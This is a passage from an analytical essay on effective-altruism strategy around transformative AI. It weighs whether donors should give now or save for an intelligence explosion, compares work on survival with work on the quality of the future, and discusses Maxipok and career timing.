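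Neither model deals well with a large number of new donors arriving at once. Cook and Corlouer list this as a limitation, but preliminary tests made them doubt it would change their advice much. They estimated the money committed to reducing AI risk in 2022 at about $4 billion, which now looks small.

### The case for waiting until the intelligence explosion

In Forethought's 30 July 2026 podcast episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson argued instead that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. They don't see AGI as a deadline, because the period after it appears may be the best time to give.

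They start with investment returns, which they think could plausibly be between tenfold and a hundredfold, since market prices don't seem to reflect the arrival of transformative AI. A hundredfold return would be hard to get from the biggest AI companies. A company worth $1.75 trillion would have to grow to $175 trillion, which is more than the whole world now produces in a year. That would require a far larger economy, which an intelligence explosion might eventually produce.

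MacAskill and Davidson also expect money to become easier to spend well. Today a charity that wants to grow has to find, assess and train good people, and many neglected fields have only a few dozen of them. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) took more than a decade to reach $1 billion a year in grants. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, a donor could expand a project by renting more computing power. They suggest using AI researchers for defence against pandemics, information security, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). They would also use them in fields that need only thinking, such as population ethics and social choice theory (the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences).

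Their remaining argument is that when thinking becomes cheap, the relative prices of many things will change faster than large institutions can adapt, so a quick donor might find extraordinary bargains. They think the patent system, for instance, will stop making sense. Suppose AI could design a useful drug for $1,000. A 20-year monopoly would be far too large a reward, and a donor who paid for the design and gave it away could save patients a lot of money. They also worry that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, so making it widely available might be another good use of money.

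MacAskill and Davidson raise several doubts themselves. New donors might fund the best projects first. Spending too much too fast could attract grifters or distort a field, and a richer world might have fewer good opportunities. A donor's values could drift during a long wait. MacAskill also worries that learning to give away huge sums well might take a series of real-world attempts that no amount of AI thinking could speed up. If so, he thinks the whole argument might fail.

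He still thinks there are good giving opportunities now, worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The best may be spending that makes it possible to give more, faster and more effectively, when the explosion comes.

### The dispute over 5%

In August, Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, published Carol N's reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The reply reports that MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

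These percentages cover nearly three and a half years, while the earlier models use yearly rates. Spread evenly, MacAskill's 5% is about 1.5% a year, well below the rate from Dickens's model for a ten-year median. Manifund's range comes to about 9–15% a year, near Cook and Corlouer's middle case. So MacAskill recommends slower spending than either model implies for someone who expects AGI soon. He can defend this, because neither model includes a period in which money buys far more than before.

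Manifund argues for spending sooner mainly because it expects total giving to grow faster than any one donor's investments. It has an interest in donors spending sooner, since it helps them do so and suggests giving $100 million to its own programme, but its main argument doesn't depend on that interest.

### The money now arriving

A lot of new money for philanthropy is on its way. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares to investors at $83 each for about $81 billion. It ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The listing matters to philanthropy because staff who have promised to give away shares now have a market in which to sell them, although employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before selling.

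In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had separately pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and the company had committed to matching those donations. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, each 1% of the company that the co-founders own is worth $17.5 billion, of which they have pledged $14 billion.

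The OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion at the time of the 2025 restructuring. The foundation committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks. That is about six times Cook and Corlouer's figure for all the money committed to AI risk in 2022, though much of the $25 billion will go to medicine.

As donors give more, each extra dollar usually does less good. Grantmakers in global health buy malaria nets before malaria vaccines because nets save lives for less money. If new donors pay for all the nets, the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving regards such a rise as good news, since it would mean that someone had already paid for the cheaper ways of saving lives. But it is also a reason for an individual donor to give before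 others do.

### When waiting beats giving now

In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of the $2 billion total in philanthropic funding. (This must mean funding for the causes Manifund has in mind, since total charitable giving is far larger.) The donor could instead invest the $1 billion until it grows to $10 billion. But Manifund thinks other donors have $100 billion a year that they have yet to give, nearly all of it in AI shares. That money also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, so the donor's $10 billion is only 1% of the total. If impact depends on a donor's share of funding, waiting reduces this donor's impact, because the share falls from 50% to 1%.

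The same reasoning gives a general condition. Call the multiple by which the donor's investments grow R, and the multiple by which total funding grows G. Let p be the chance that the money is still usable for its purpose, which requires that the donor still controls it, still cares about the cause, and still has something left to influence. Finally, let q be the change in what a dollar achieves for any reason other than competition from other donors, such as cheap AI labour. Now take one dollar that would do one unit of good today. If the donor saves it, it becomes R dollars, usable with probability p. Each does q/G units of good, because in Manifund's model a dollar's impact falls in proportion to total funding. Waiting therefore wins if

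p × R × q > G.

In the example, R is 10 and G is 500. Even if the money is certain to be usable, waiting is better only if q is above 50.

G is so large because new donors multiply funding by 50, from $2 billion to $100 billion a year, and the growth of AI shares multiplies it by another ten. But the donor's own investments also grow tenfold, so the two tenfold increases cancel and the condition becomes p × q > 50. A hundredfold return would cancel too. High returns on AI shares help a donor gain on other donors only if the others don't own the same shares, but the people about to give the most got rich by owning them.

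Manifund's figure of 50 is probably too high for most causes. A trillion dollars a year is well above the roughly $600 billion that Americans now give to all charities, and much of the new money will go to medicine, where it won't compete with research on digital minds. A better figure is the growth a donor expects in funding for their own cause. The share-of-funding rule may also exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much progress. If so, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending to the power of 0.7, and the condition becomes p × R × q > G^0.7.

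The table shows how large p × q has to be for waiting to win, if AI shares rise tenfold for everybody.

| New donors multiply funding by | Needed if impact depends on share of funding | Needed on Cook and Corlouer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (no new donors) | 1 | 0.5 |

Diminishing returns also limit how much cheap AI labour can help. If AI makes research a hundred times cheaper, a dollar buys a hundred times as much work, but on the same guess this produces only 100^0.3, or about four, times as much progress, so q is about 4. If there is a 70% chance that the money is still usable, p × q is about 2.8. That is far too low to justify saving if new donors multiply funding by 50, and just high enough if they multiply it by ten and Cook and Corlouer are right about diminishing returns.

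One commenter on Manifund's post doubted that donors could get outsized returns so easily. Manifund replied that obvious AI investments had done extremely well in recent years, but that giving would grow even faster. The commenter agreed about giving, but argued that if Nvidia were certain to keep soaring, more people would buy it. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing and were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*.

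Applying the condition with averages can make waiting look better than it is, because AI shares might do best in the futures where money is least useful. Suppose there is an even chance that the shares rise 19-fold but the money is usable only half the time, or that they stay flat and the money is always usable. The average return is tenfold and the average chance of being able to use the money is 75%, which suggests a usable return of 7.5 times the original sum. The correct figure is 5.25 times, because the 19-fold gain is usable only half the time.

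The case for waiting also weakens as more donors wait. If every large donor holds back until the explosion, there is less funding this year and more later, so a dollar given now does more good by comparison. This problem doesn't arise in the earlier models because they treat all donors as one.

Whether to spend now or save depends mainly on q, how much a dollar can achieve during the intelligence explosion compared with today. The return on AI shares mostly cancels out. Pledges and share prices give some idea of how much new money is coming, and reasonable guesses about p probably differ by a factor of about three. But guesses about q range from nearly zero to perhaps a hundred.

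### Whether a dollar achieves more before arrival

Zvi Mowshowitz puts q close to zero. In *AI #181*, he calls MacAskill's position "bonkers" and tells donors who expect an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as fast as they can to make it go well. He thinks that by the time the money has grown, either everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well. If things are going well, he thinks funding will be plentiful and the highest-leverage opportunities will have passed. He also objects that investing in AI companies may speed up the problem. He accepts hedging across different possible futures and doesn't object to people saving for themselves.

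This is a strong argument against saving until after the transition, whereas MacAskill wants to spend while the outcome is still open. In the earlier model of lock-in, with outcomes closing at 20% a year, two-thirds are still open two years after arrival. But Mowshowitz is right that some opportunities close sooner, since money spent in 2030 can't change which safety rules AI companies followed in 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecast of an explosion in 2027 is another problem for the 5% figure, because a donor who kept 95% until the end of 2029 could miss the period they were saving for.

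Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar view to Mowshowitz's in a 2021 online discussion, saying that money would probably be almost worthless after AGI. He thought that either everyone would be dead, or people might live in a utopia where money no longer mattered. Even if money could still buy things, it could no longer buy much reduction in existential risk. Kokotajlo did see a point in getting rich during the run-up to AGI, to pay for last-ditch safety work just before AI takes off. That would still be saving, but with an earlier deadline than MacAskill's.

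Another participant replied that money might keep its value for a different purpose. Suppose donations can no longer reduce existential risk, and a donor wants to create as many happy beings as possible. The donor's fortune would be tiny compared with the world's wealth, so spending it wouldn't noticeably raise the price of creating them, and the last dollar would do nearly as much good as the first. Kokotajlo answered that an early dollar spent on survival does far more good than any of those later ones. Both could be right, because a dollar could still do good after arrival, but much less than it would have done before. A third participant pointed out that people will always want some services from other people, so money should keep some use.

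Carol N thinks MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly because MacAskill believes the best futures are a narrow target, so steering towards them is worth more than preventing extinction. On that view, a donor may find it easier to see where to steer once the intelligence explosion has begun. A donor who shares Mowshowitz's view is mostly paying to prevent a disaster, and needs to do that before it happens.

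Manifund has a different worry about spending late, which is that waiting until AI is better and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. MacAskill suggests that a donor could even let an aligned AI run a foundation. Manifund's objection is still a little unfair, because human trustees could assign the work to AI systems and keep control of the money. But they would have to check the results, so for alignment in particular, q may depend more on people's ability to judge research than on its price.

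Some opportunities also have fixed dates. Manifund expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US election and probably a lot more in 2028, and thinks having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Donors can't usefully spend money on an election after it is over. It is less clear that elections are a good opportunity for philanthropy, since American charities may not support candidates and an extra million dollars would compete with the other $20 billion.

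Some resilience work takes a long time however much money is available. Denkenberger, commenting on Carol N's post, gave the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work should happen well before AGI because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will be much higher near its arrival.

### Organisations that grow at human speed

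Manifund argues that giving now also helps build organisations that donors can fund later. New organisations have to work out what to do, build trust among their staff, and persuade outsiders to take them seriously. Donors need practice too, and can learn from early grants only after seeing how they turn out. Manifund doubts that anyone can go quickly from giving away small sums to giving away huge ones. It cites the American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who tried, but offers no evidence that her giving has gone badly.

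MacAskill agrees that donors should pay now for things that will help them give later, so the disagreement is about how much this costs. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, and well-run organisations can at best double their budgets every year. If the donor gives away 5% by the end of 2029, that supports budgets of about $150 million a year, which could grow to $1.2 billion a year after three years. If the other $9.5 billion has meanwhile grown to $95 billion, spending it over three years would require organisations able to use about $32 billion a year, more than 25 times what the funded organisations could use.

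If the donor gives away 30–50% instead, the organisations could use $7–12 billion a year and the remaining fortune would provide $17–23 billion a year, which is a much smaller mismatch. So if organisations keep growing at human speed, Manifund's range is far more sensible than 5%. MacAskill's figure makes sense only if AI labour removes the hiring bottleneck, and even AI researchers would need somebody to choose their projects and act on their findings.

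A donor could start small, but needs to fund enough grantees now to learn whether AI tools let them expand quickly in 2027 without a drop in quality. If the tools do, that is a good reason to hold more money back. If they don't, the donor can raise spending while there is still time for organisations to grow.

### Small donors

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The main reason is presumably that a small donor can spend everything on today's best opportunities without using them up. Suppose there are $300 million of excellent opportunities a year that do 10 units of good per dollar, everything else available now does 1, and money saved for later would do 5. Someone with $10,000 should give it now and do 10 units of good per dollar. Someone with $10 billion would average less than 1.3 by giving it all away this year, so they should fund the excellent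 opportunities and save the rest.

This assumes the large donor has left some excellent opportunities unfunded. If a very rich foundation has already paid for all of them, the small donor is choosing among weaker ones, and waiting might look better. But small donors may know about projects that are too small or too local for a big foundation to find. They also can't do much to exploit the bargains MacAskill and Davidson expect, because many of these would probably take a large organisation to find and carry out.

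*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes the choice facing an ordinary donor, a biologist who has pledged part of their income to charity. If superintelligence goes horribly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. Both possibilities seemed to be reasons to give generously to global health now.

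Caleb Maresca, whose model of saving before arrival appeared earlier, replied that there are outcomes in between. AI might put billions of people with no savings out of work while returns to capital rise, and donors who had saved could then help them. Animals might still need help in a future that was good for humans. Tristan Cook thought capital would most likely be useless by then because he expects human extinction or disempowerment. He also suspects, less confidently, that a good outcome would be too strange for individual fortunes to matter.

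Jackson Wagner, another commenter, expected ordinary people to still have some influence during the transition. Donors would have more money by then and a clearer idea of what mattered, but so would everyone else, and fewer problems would be neglected. Wagner thought Maresca's scenario was too specific to justify saving everything for it. The objection is even stronger for ScienceMon, because malaria kills children every year and a donor can save some of them now. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today needs a very good reason to wait.

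### Ways to bind a future donor

Saving works only if the donor eventually gives the money to something their present self would approve of. If there is a 5% chance each year that a donor loses interest or changes aims, the chance that they stay committed is 81% after four years and 36% after 20. This drift is therefore a modest problem for a donor who expects transformative AI before 2030, but it becomes severe if the wait lasts decades. The risk could also rise suddenly if the donor's fortune grows a hundredfold, because many people will then suggest new ways to spend it.

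A public pledge creates some pressure to give but usually no legal duty. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stronger commitment, in which the donor irrevocably hands control of the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. But the foundation can still drift from the donor's aims. Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that paid for it.

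American law makes very slow giving awkward. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets every year, or roughly 17% over the period in which MacAskill's draft suggests giving 5%. A donor who wanted to give that slowly would have to keep much of the money elsewhere. One option is a donor-advised fund, an account that belongs to a charity but pays out on the donor's recommendation. The donor can't take money back for personal use but has no legal deadline for giving it away, so the fund does much more to prevent selfish spending than to prevent endless delay.

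Strict instructions would prevent drift but lose much of the benefit of waiting, since the donor will know more later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 for loans to young married craftsmen who had completed apprenticeships, and told the cities to run the funds for 200 years. Both funds grew into the millions, but apprenticeships declined and the cities had trouble finding borrowers who qualified. If a donor told a foundation in 2026 to fund a particular method of aligning language models, those instructions could be obsolete in two years.

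The foundation's constitution should probably fix the purpose of the money and the pace of spending, and leave the choice of projects to the trustees. It could name a broad aim, such as keeping power widely spread, and release most of the money when an independent panel decides that an intelligence explosion has begun. The panel might recognise this too late, so the foundation should also have a minimum rate of spending. If it spent only a required minimum of a fifth of its assets each year from 2027, it would still have 41% of its original money after four years, before investment returns.

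## How the case for acting before arrival compares with the case for acting later

Working time, unlike a donor's money, can't be saved for the intelligence explosion. Someone choosing a career in 2026 has to decide now whether to work on the problems that could end human control or on the ones that will remain if humans keep control. The choice depends on how likely humanity is to get through the transition, how good the future would be afterwards, and how much one more person can change either.

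### Why survival might come first

Defenders of the all-or-nothing view are right that a takeover by misaligned AI would end every plan people had left for later. Preventing a takeover therefore protects the value of nearly everything else people might do. Most of that other work, such as writing good rules for mining asteroids, doesn't help align AI systems in return.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on alignment and control at only around 1,000, despite the attention AI gets. If progress depends on a field's percentage growth, an extra researcher contributes 50 times as much to a field of 1,000 people as to one of 50,000.

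AI safety may well attract far more resources later. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) notes that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that would kill every American by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion in total. Forethought doesn't expect governments to spend that much, but it expects them to spend far more as the danger becomes obvious. A small charity that has some influence over AI safety today would then have hardly any, so it should act before governments and wealthy donors get involved.

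Survival work also tends to need less agreement. A single foundation can pay for alignment research, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic, without anyone else's approval. Rules about AI rights or space usually need legislation, often in several countries.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter drew the natural conclusion that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, people should reduce it first and turn to other problems once it is lower. MacAskill agreed, but only if somebody will take up the neglected problems later, and he thought people overstate the case for postponing them. That condition is fair, but survival still comes first for anyone who thinks takeover is both likely and preventable, and the argument about lost options doesn't show on its own that it is both.

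### Survival multiplied by quality

The Better Futures model makes the comparison more exact by expressing the future's expected value as S × F, where S (Surviving) is the probability that humanity survives and F (Flourishing) is the quality of the future if it does. Quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a "best feasible future", so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. A future worth less than a thousandth of that counts as a failure to survive, even if some people are alive in it.

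The values of S and F here are illustrative. If survival (S) is 0.8 and quality (F) is 0.1, their product is 0.08. Raising survival by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising quality by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008. In general, a point of survival adds F/100 and a point of quality adds S/100, so a point of quality is worth S/F times as much.

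| Survival (S) | Quality (F) | Gain from one point of survival | Gain from one point of quality | Quality wins if a point costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 times a point of survival |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 times |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 times |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 times |

If quality is already 0.9, a point of survival is worth slightly more than a point of quality. Survival is also the better buy in the first row if a point of quality costs ten times as much, because the money that buys one point of survival (a gain of 0.001) then buys only a tenth of a point of quality (a gain of 0.0008). Someone who thinks humanity will probably lose control, as in the third row, should still prefer quality if the two cost the same, but not if quality costs three times as much.

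F already includes the improvements later generations will make. Someone who expects survivors to fix most of the remaining problems should therefore use a high F, which raises their estimate of the value of survival work.

Forethought prefers to compare the effects of shrinking each problem by the same proportion. If the chance of survival is 0.8 and the quality of the future given survival is 0.1, removing 1% of the risk to survival adds 0.0002 to expected value, while removing 1% of the shortfall in quality adds 0.0072, or 36 times as much. This measure overstates the case for improving quality, because 1% of a large shortfall is a bigger change than 1% of a small one, and much of the shortfall in quality may be impossible to remove.

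Forethought then roughly guesses that lost quality is a problem about 100 times as large as the risk to survival, gets 10 to 100 times less attention, and is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Combined, these guesses imply that work on quality is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. But Forethought concludes only that quality is at least roughly comparable in priority. It is evidently much less confident than these numbers would suggest, and says that if the case fails, the reason is probably that no one can make progress on quality.

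The model treats S and F as separate, but a world that needs saving is probably a badly run one. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. The average quality is 10%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they saved has an expected quality of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the average quality would suggest. The example assumes a very strong link between danger and being badly run. That link is weaker if AI is dangerous mainly because alignment is a hard technical problem, since well-run worlds would then need saving too.

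The philosopher David Thorstad raised another doubt about survival work, which the Global Priorities Institute summarises. Surviving one danger is worth less if another will soon follow. Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r. Removing the risk for this century alone raises it to 1/r, a gain of 1 whether r is 20% or 1%. Eliminating a large risk for one century is therefore worth no more than eliminating a small one, unless the risk falls afterwards. Defenders of survival work usually expect it to fall, because an aligned superintelligence could help prevent later catastrophes. Continuing risk also weakens the case for improving the quality of the future. Making every future century 10% better is worth 9.9 centuries if the risk is 1% a century, but only 0.4 of a century if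 it is 20%.

### Whether the best futures are a narrow target

The low figure for quality comes mostly from *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in Forethought's series. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of a best feasible future. They claim that few of the futures humanity might reach would qualify unless people made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes. They compare reaching a mostly great future to sailing to a small and distant island.

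"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live more or less as they like, on an Earth with a restored environment and very little animal suffering. It argues that even this society could go badly wrong. People might own digital beings as they now own software. Society might stay in one solar system, when a galaxy full of flourishing could be worth billions of times more. Or it might fill space with blissful machines without friendships or knowledge, which would be a great success on one theory of wellbeing and an enormous waste on another.

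A single flaw can greatly reduce the future's value if the factors that determine it are multiplied rather than added. Suppose the future scores 60% on each of five independent factors, such as its size and its treatment of digital beings. Its average score is 60%, but its value is 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the maximum. Even with 90% on each factor, its value would be only about 59%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that most societies since the invention of farming have tolerated slavery, the subjugation of women or something comparably bad, and that often even the victims didn't see it as wrong. This is good evidence that people overlook serious flaws, but weaker evidence that such flaws will remove nine-tenths of the value of a future in which people are rich and have good AI advice.

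If the common-sense utopia is worth 10% of a best feasible future, then a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction is worth twice as much as a guarantee of the utopia. Most people would find that absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble could be wrong even if its expected value were higher. But anyone who would keep the utopia because they think it is worth more than the gamble should value it at well above 10% of the best future. Much of the case for quality therefore depends on thinking that a vastly bigger good future is vastly better.

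### Whether people would find the target anyway

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Perhaps people who keep control of AI and have time to reflect would work out what is good and then do it.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes two ways society could reach a near-best future. Most people might come to agree on the correct moral view and want to act on it. Or only some might, and trade with everyone else for the resources they need. The essay considers the second more likely. In such a trade, people who care about distant galaxies could get most of them by giving up things on Earth that others value more.

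Nick Bostrom suggested roughly that any civilisation that is good enough will drift over time towards the best path. MacAskill and Guive Assadi answer in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. People who do want to use their wealth for moral ends could also be mistaken about what is good, and spend it on, for example, endless temples to a favourite god.

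A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the essay, gave a better reason to expect agreement. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should agree more as they share evidence and arguments. But if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, sharing information won't make them agree. So how much agreement to expect depends on how many powerful people are open to changing their aims, and someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has less reason to expect it.

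Someone who thinks people would get things right by reflecting should still care a great deal about whether they get to reflect, and so has reason to work on quality. Suppose there is an even chance that survivors will set up a good process of reflection, and that quality is 0.9 with it and 0.02 without it. Expected quality is then 0.46. If the chance of survival is 0.8, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.0046 to expected value. Raising the chance of reflection by one percentage point adds 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.01, or about 0.007.

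MacAskill's practical aim is similar to his opponents'. He wants a "viatopia", his word for a society that can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like, because existential risk is low and many moral views can flourish. He and his opponents mainly disagree about whether this will come about by itself. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* says that it will take people trying very hard, even when the best course seems strange at first.

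### The dispute over Maxipok

Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, the rule that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. People who followed it would put nearly all their effort into survival.

MacAskill and Assadi give an example where the rule goes wrong. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would permanently make the future 5% worse by reducing diversity and controlling citizens. They split the effect of any action into two parts:

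change in value = (S₁ − S₀) × F₀ + S₁ × (F₁ − F₀),

where 0 marks the values without the action and 1 the values with it. If the future without the government has quality 1, the first part is 0.01 × 1 and the second is 1 × (−0.05). The total is −0.04. Maxipok looks only at the first part, so it recommends the world government.

The rule would work if futures fell into two clusters, one nearly worthless and one nearly ideal, because then all that would matter is which cluster humanity ended up in. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy. Bostrom's idea of drifting towards the best path would support it. So would an upper limit on how good things can get, if it were low enough for most surviving societies to come near it but high enough that the world isn't already there. There is probably no such limit on how bad things can get, so very bad futures could still vary enormously.

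Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary good uses. In one survey, more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Studies of light, sound and weight are evidence against this, since perceived intensity rises much more slowly than the stimulus. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, but they reply that different groups will probably divide up space, and that if one group holds 30% of all resources and uses them in the best way, the future is worth roughly 30% of the maximum. They also argue that somebody unsure whether futures cluster should expect some to fall in the middle.

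One commenter on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and a single counterexample doesn't refute it. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value and therefore count as existential catastrophes themselves.

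Part of the dispute is therefore a matter of definition. A stable dictatorship might, for example, be worth 5% of a best feasible future. Humanity would count as having survived under Forethought's threshold of a thousandth, so preventing the dictatorship would improve the quality of the future. Under the commenter's threshold of a tenth, preventing it would reduce existential risk, so two people could do the same work and disagree about whether they were following Maxipok.

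Another commenter imagined space divided among a vast number of groups. The value of the future would then be an average over all of them, which would be hard for anybody to shift, so the priority would be to survive until the division. This argument seems right about efforts to influence one group among millions. It is less convincing about efforts to shape the rules of the division, because those rules affect every group at once.

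There is also a political objection, which is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last. Maxipok may therefore be a good rule for treaties even if it is a bad one for setting research priorities. MacAskill and Assadi would replace it with a focus on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That threshold is hard to apply because nobody can measure a change that small.

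### Caring about quality and acting early

None of this is a reason to wait, because many choices that affect quality come early, including what values the first AGI systems have and whether the most powerful countries are still democracies when those systems arrive.

Forethought suggests working on "baby" versions of later problems, as AI safety researchers do when they test methods on today's models. Choosing how current AI systems should behave is practice for choosing the values of a superintelligence, and rules about asteroid mining could set a precedent for rules about the stars. In a sense, this approach has already worked once. MacAskill and Philip Trammell recall that work on AI takeover looked hopelessly speculative when there were only one or two places to do it, and that they were sceptical themselves. This example may be unrepresentative, though, because people tend to remember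 the speculative fields that succeeded.

Some quality problems are better left until later. If early work on distant space settlement has a 90% chance of being irrelevant, the gain of 0.008 in the first row of the earlier table falls to 0.0008, just below the gain from survival. The test for deferral applies to each problem separately, so caring about quality doesn't by itself determine when to work on it.

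People therefore have to decide what they most want to affect and judge how long they will be able to affect it. The table shows the recommended action for each combination.

| What someone believes | Work to do now | What to leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Survival matters most, and arrival settles it | Alignment research, and getting companies to use it | Almost everything else |
| Survival matters most, and stays in doubt through the transition | Alignment research, plus training people to direct and check AI researchers | Much of the technical work |
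| Quality matters most, and early choices fix it | Preventing AI-enabled coups, choosing AI systems' values, drafting rules for digital beings | Deciding what an ideal future would contain |
| Quality matters most, and stays open for a long time | Keeping power widely spread, building skills and institutions | Most moral and political choices |

Only the last row gives much support to waiting, and even that row includes work to do now. The first three rows differ far more in what to work on than in when to do it.

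### Leverage if AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045

The date of arrival also affects how much one person's work achieves. MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought considered three cases, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They compared the leverage in each case, meaning how much difference extra money or work would make, and set aside how likely each case is.

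They used nearly the same two-part split as in the Maxipok dispute. The value of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would otherwise be. The value of work on quality is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. For the first calculation, they estimated the quality of the future in each case by multiplying four probabilities: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding mistakes in reflecting on those values or combining them. Taylor's figures for 2035, for example, were 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.27.

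| Fully automated AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate of quality | MacAskill's estimate of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much more doubtful about people's values, but both think 2035 is the best date. A very fast explosion in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power. They think China would be more likely to lead by 2045, and they expect authoritarian governments to make worse use of the future. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which reduces the advantage of 2035 from 93% to 75%.) Someone less worried about China, or more worried about the United States, could easily rank 2045 above 2035.

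The future is worth 30–50% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, so work to prevent AI takeover has more leverage in the 2027 case only if it reduces the risk by 30–50% more. MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers meet this condition, because they can start immediately, the risk is higher in the 2027 case, and fewer other people will be working on it. With more time, governments and philanthropists will see the danger and spend heavily, so a small group's share of the effort shrinks. Small groups may also lose access to the people building AI. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to influence a government project or a Chinese one.

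Small groups also benefit from more time in other ways. MacAskill and Taylor cite past growth in effective altruism of 10–25% a year. If that continued, the movement would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Donors would also have longer to find good projects. The essay therefore concludes that donors trying to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AI arrives around 2035, while people working on quality have the most if AI takes more than ten years to arrive, because humanity is then more likely to avoid takeover. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure whether quality itself becomes easier to improve with time, and they present all of this as a rough research note.

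Researchers still have to multiply leverage by probability. Suppose a researcher gives the 2027 case a 20% chance and the 2035 case a 30% chance, and could reduce takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 case and one in the 2035 case. Using Taylor's estimates, the 2027 case contributes 0.2 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.084 and the 2035 case contributes 0.3 × 1 × 0.27 = 0.081. These are nearly equal, so the researcher has no strong reason to plan for only one case.

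### Careers and skills

An experienced alignment researcher should probably keep working on preventing AI takeover, and favour methods that people could use within a year or two. For students, the choice depends more on how many years remain before transformative AI arrives. Suppose two years of training would double what a student achieves in each later year. Training first would then achieve more than starting work immediately if more than four years remain. With one year left, the student would achieve nothing, because they would still be training. With nine years left, they would achieve the equivalent of 14 years of untrained work instead of nine.

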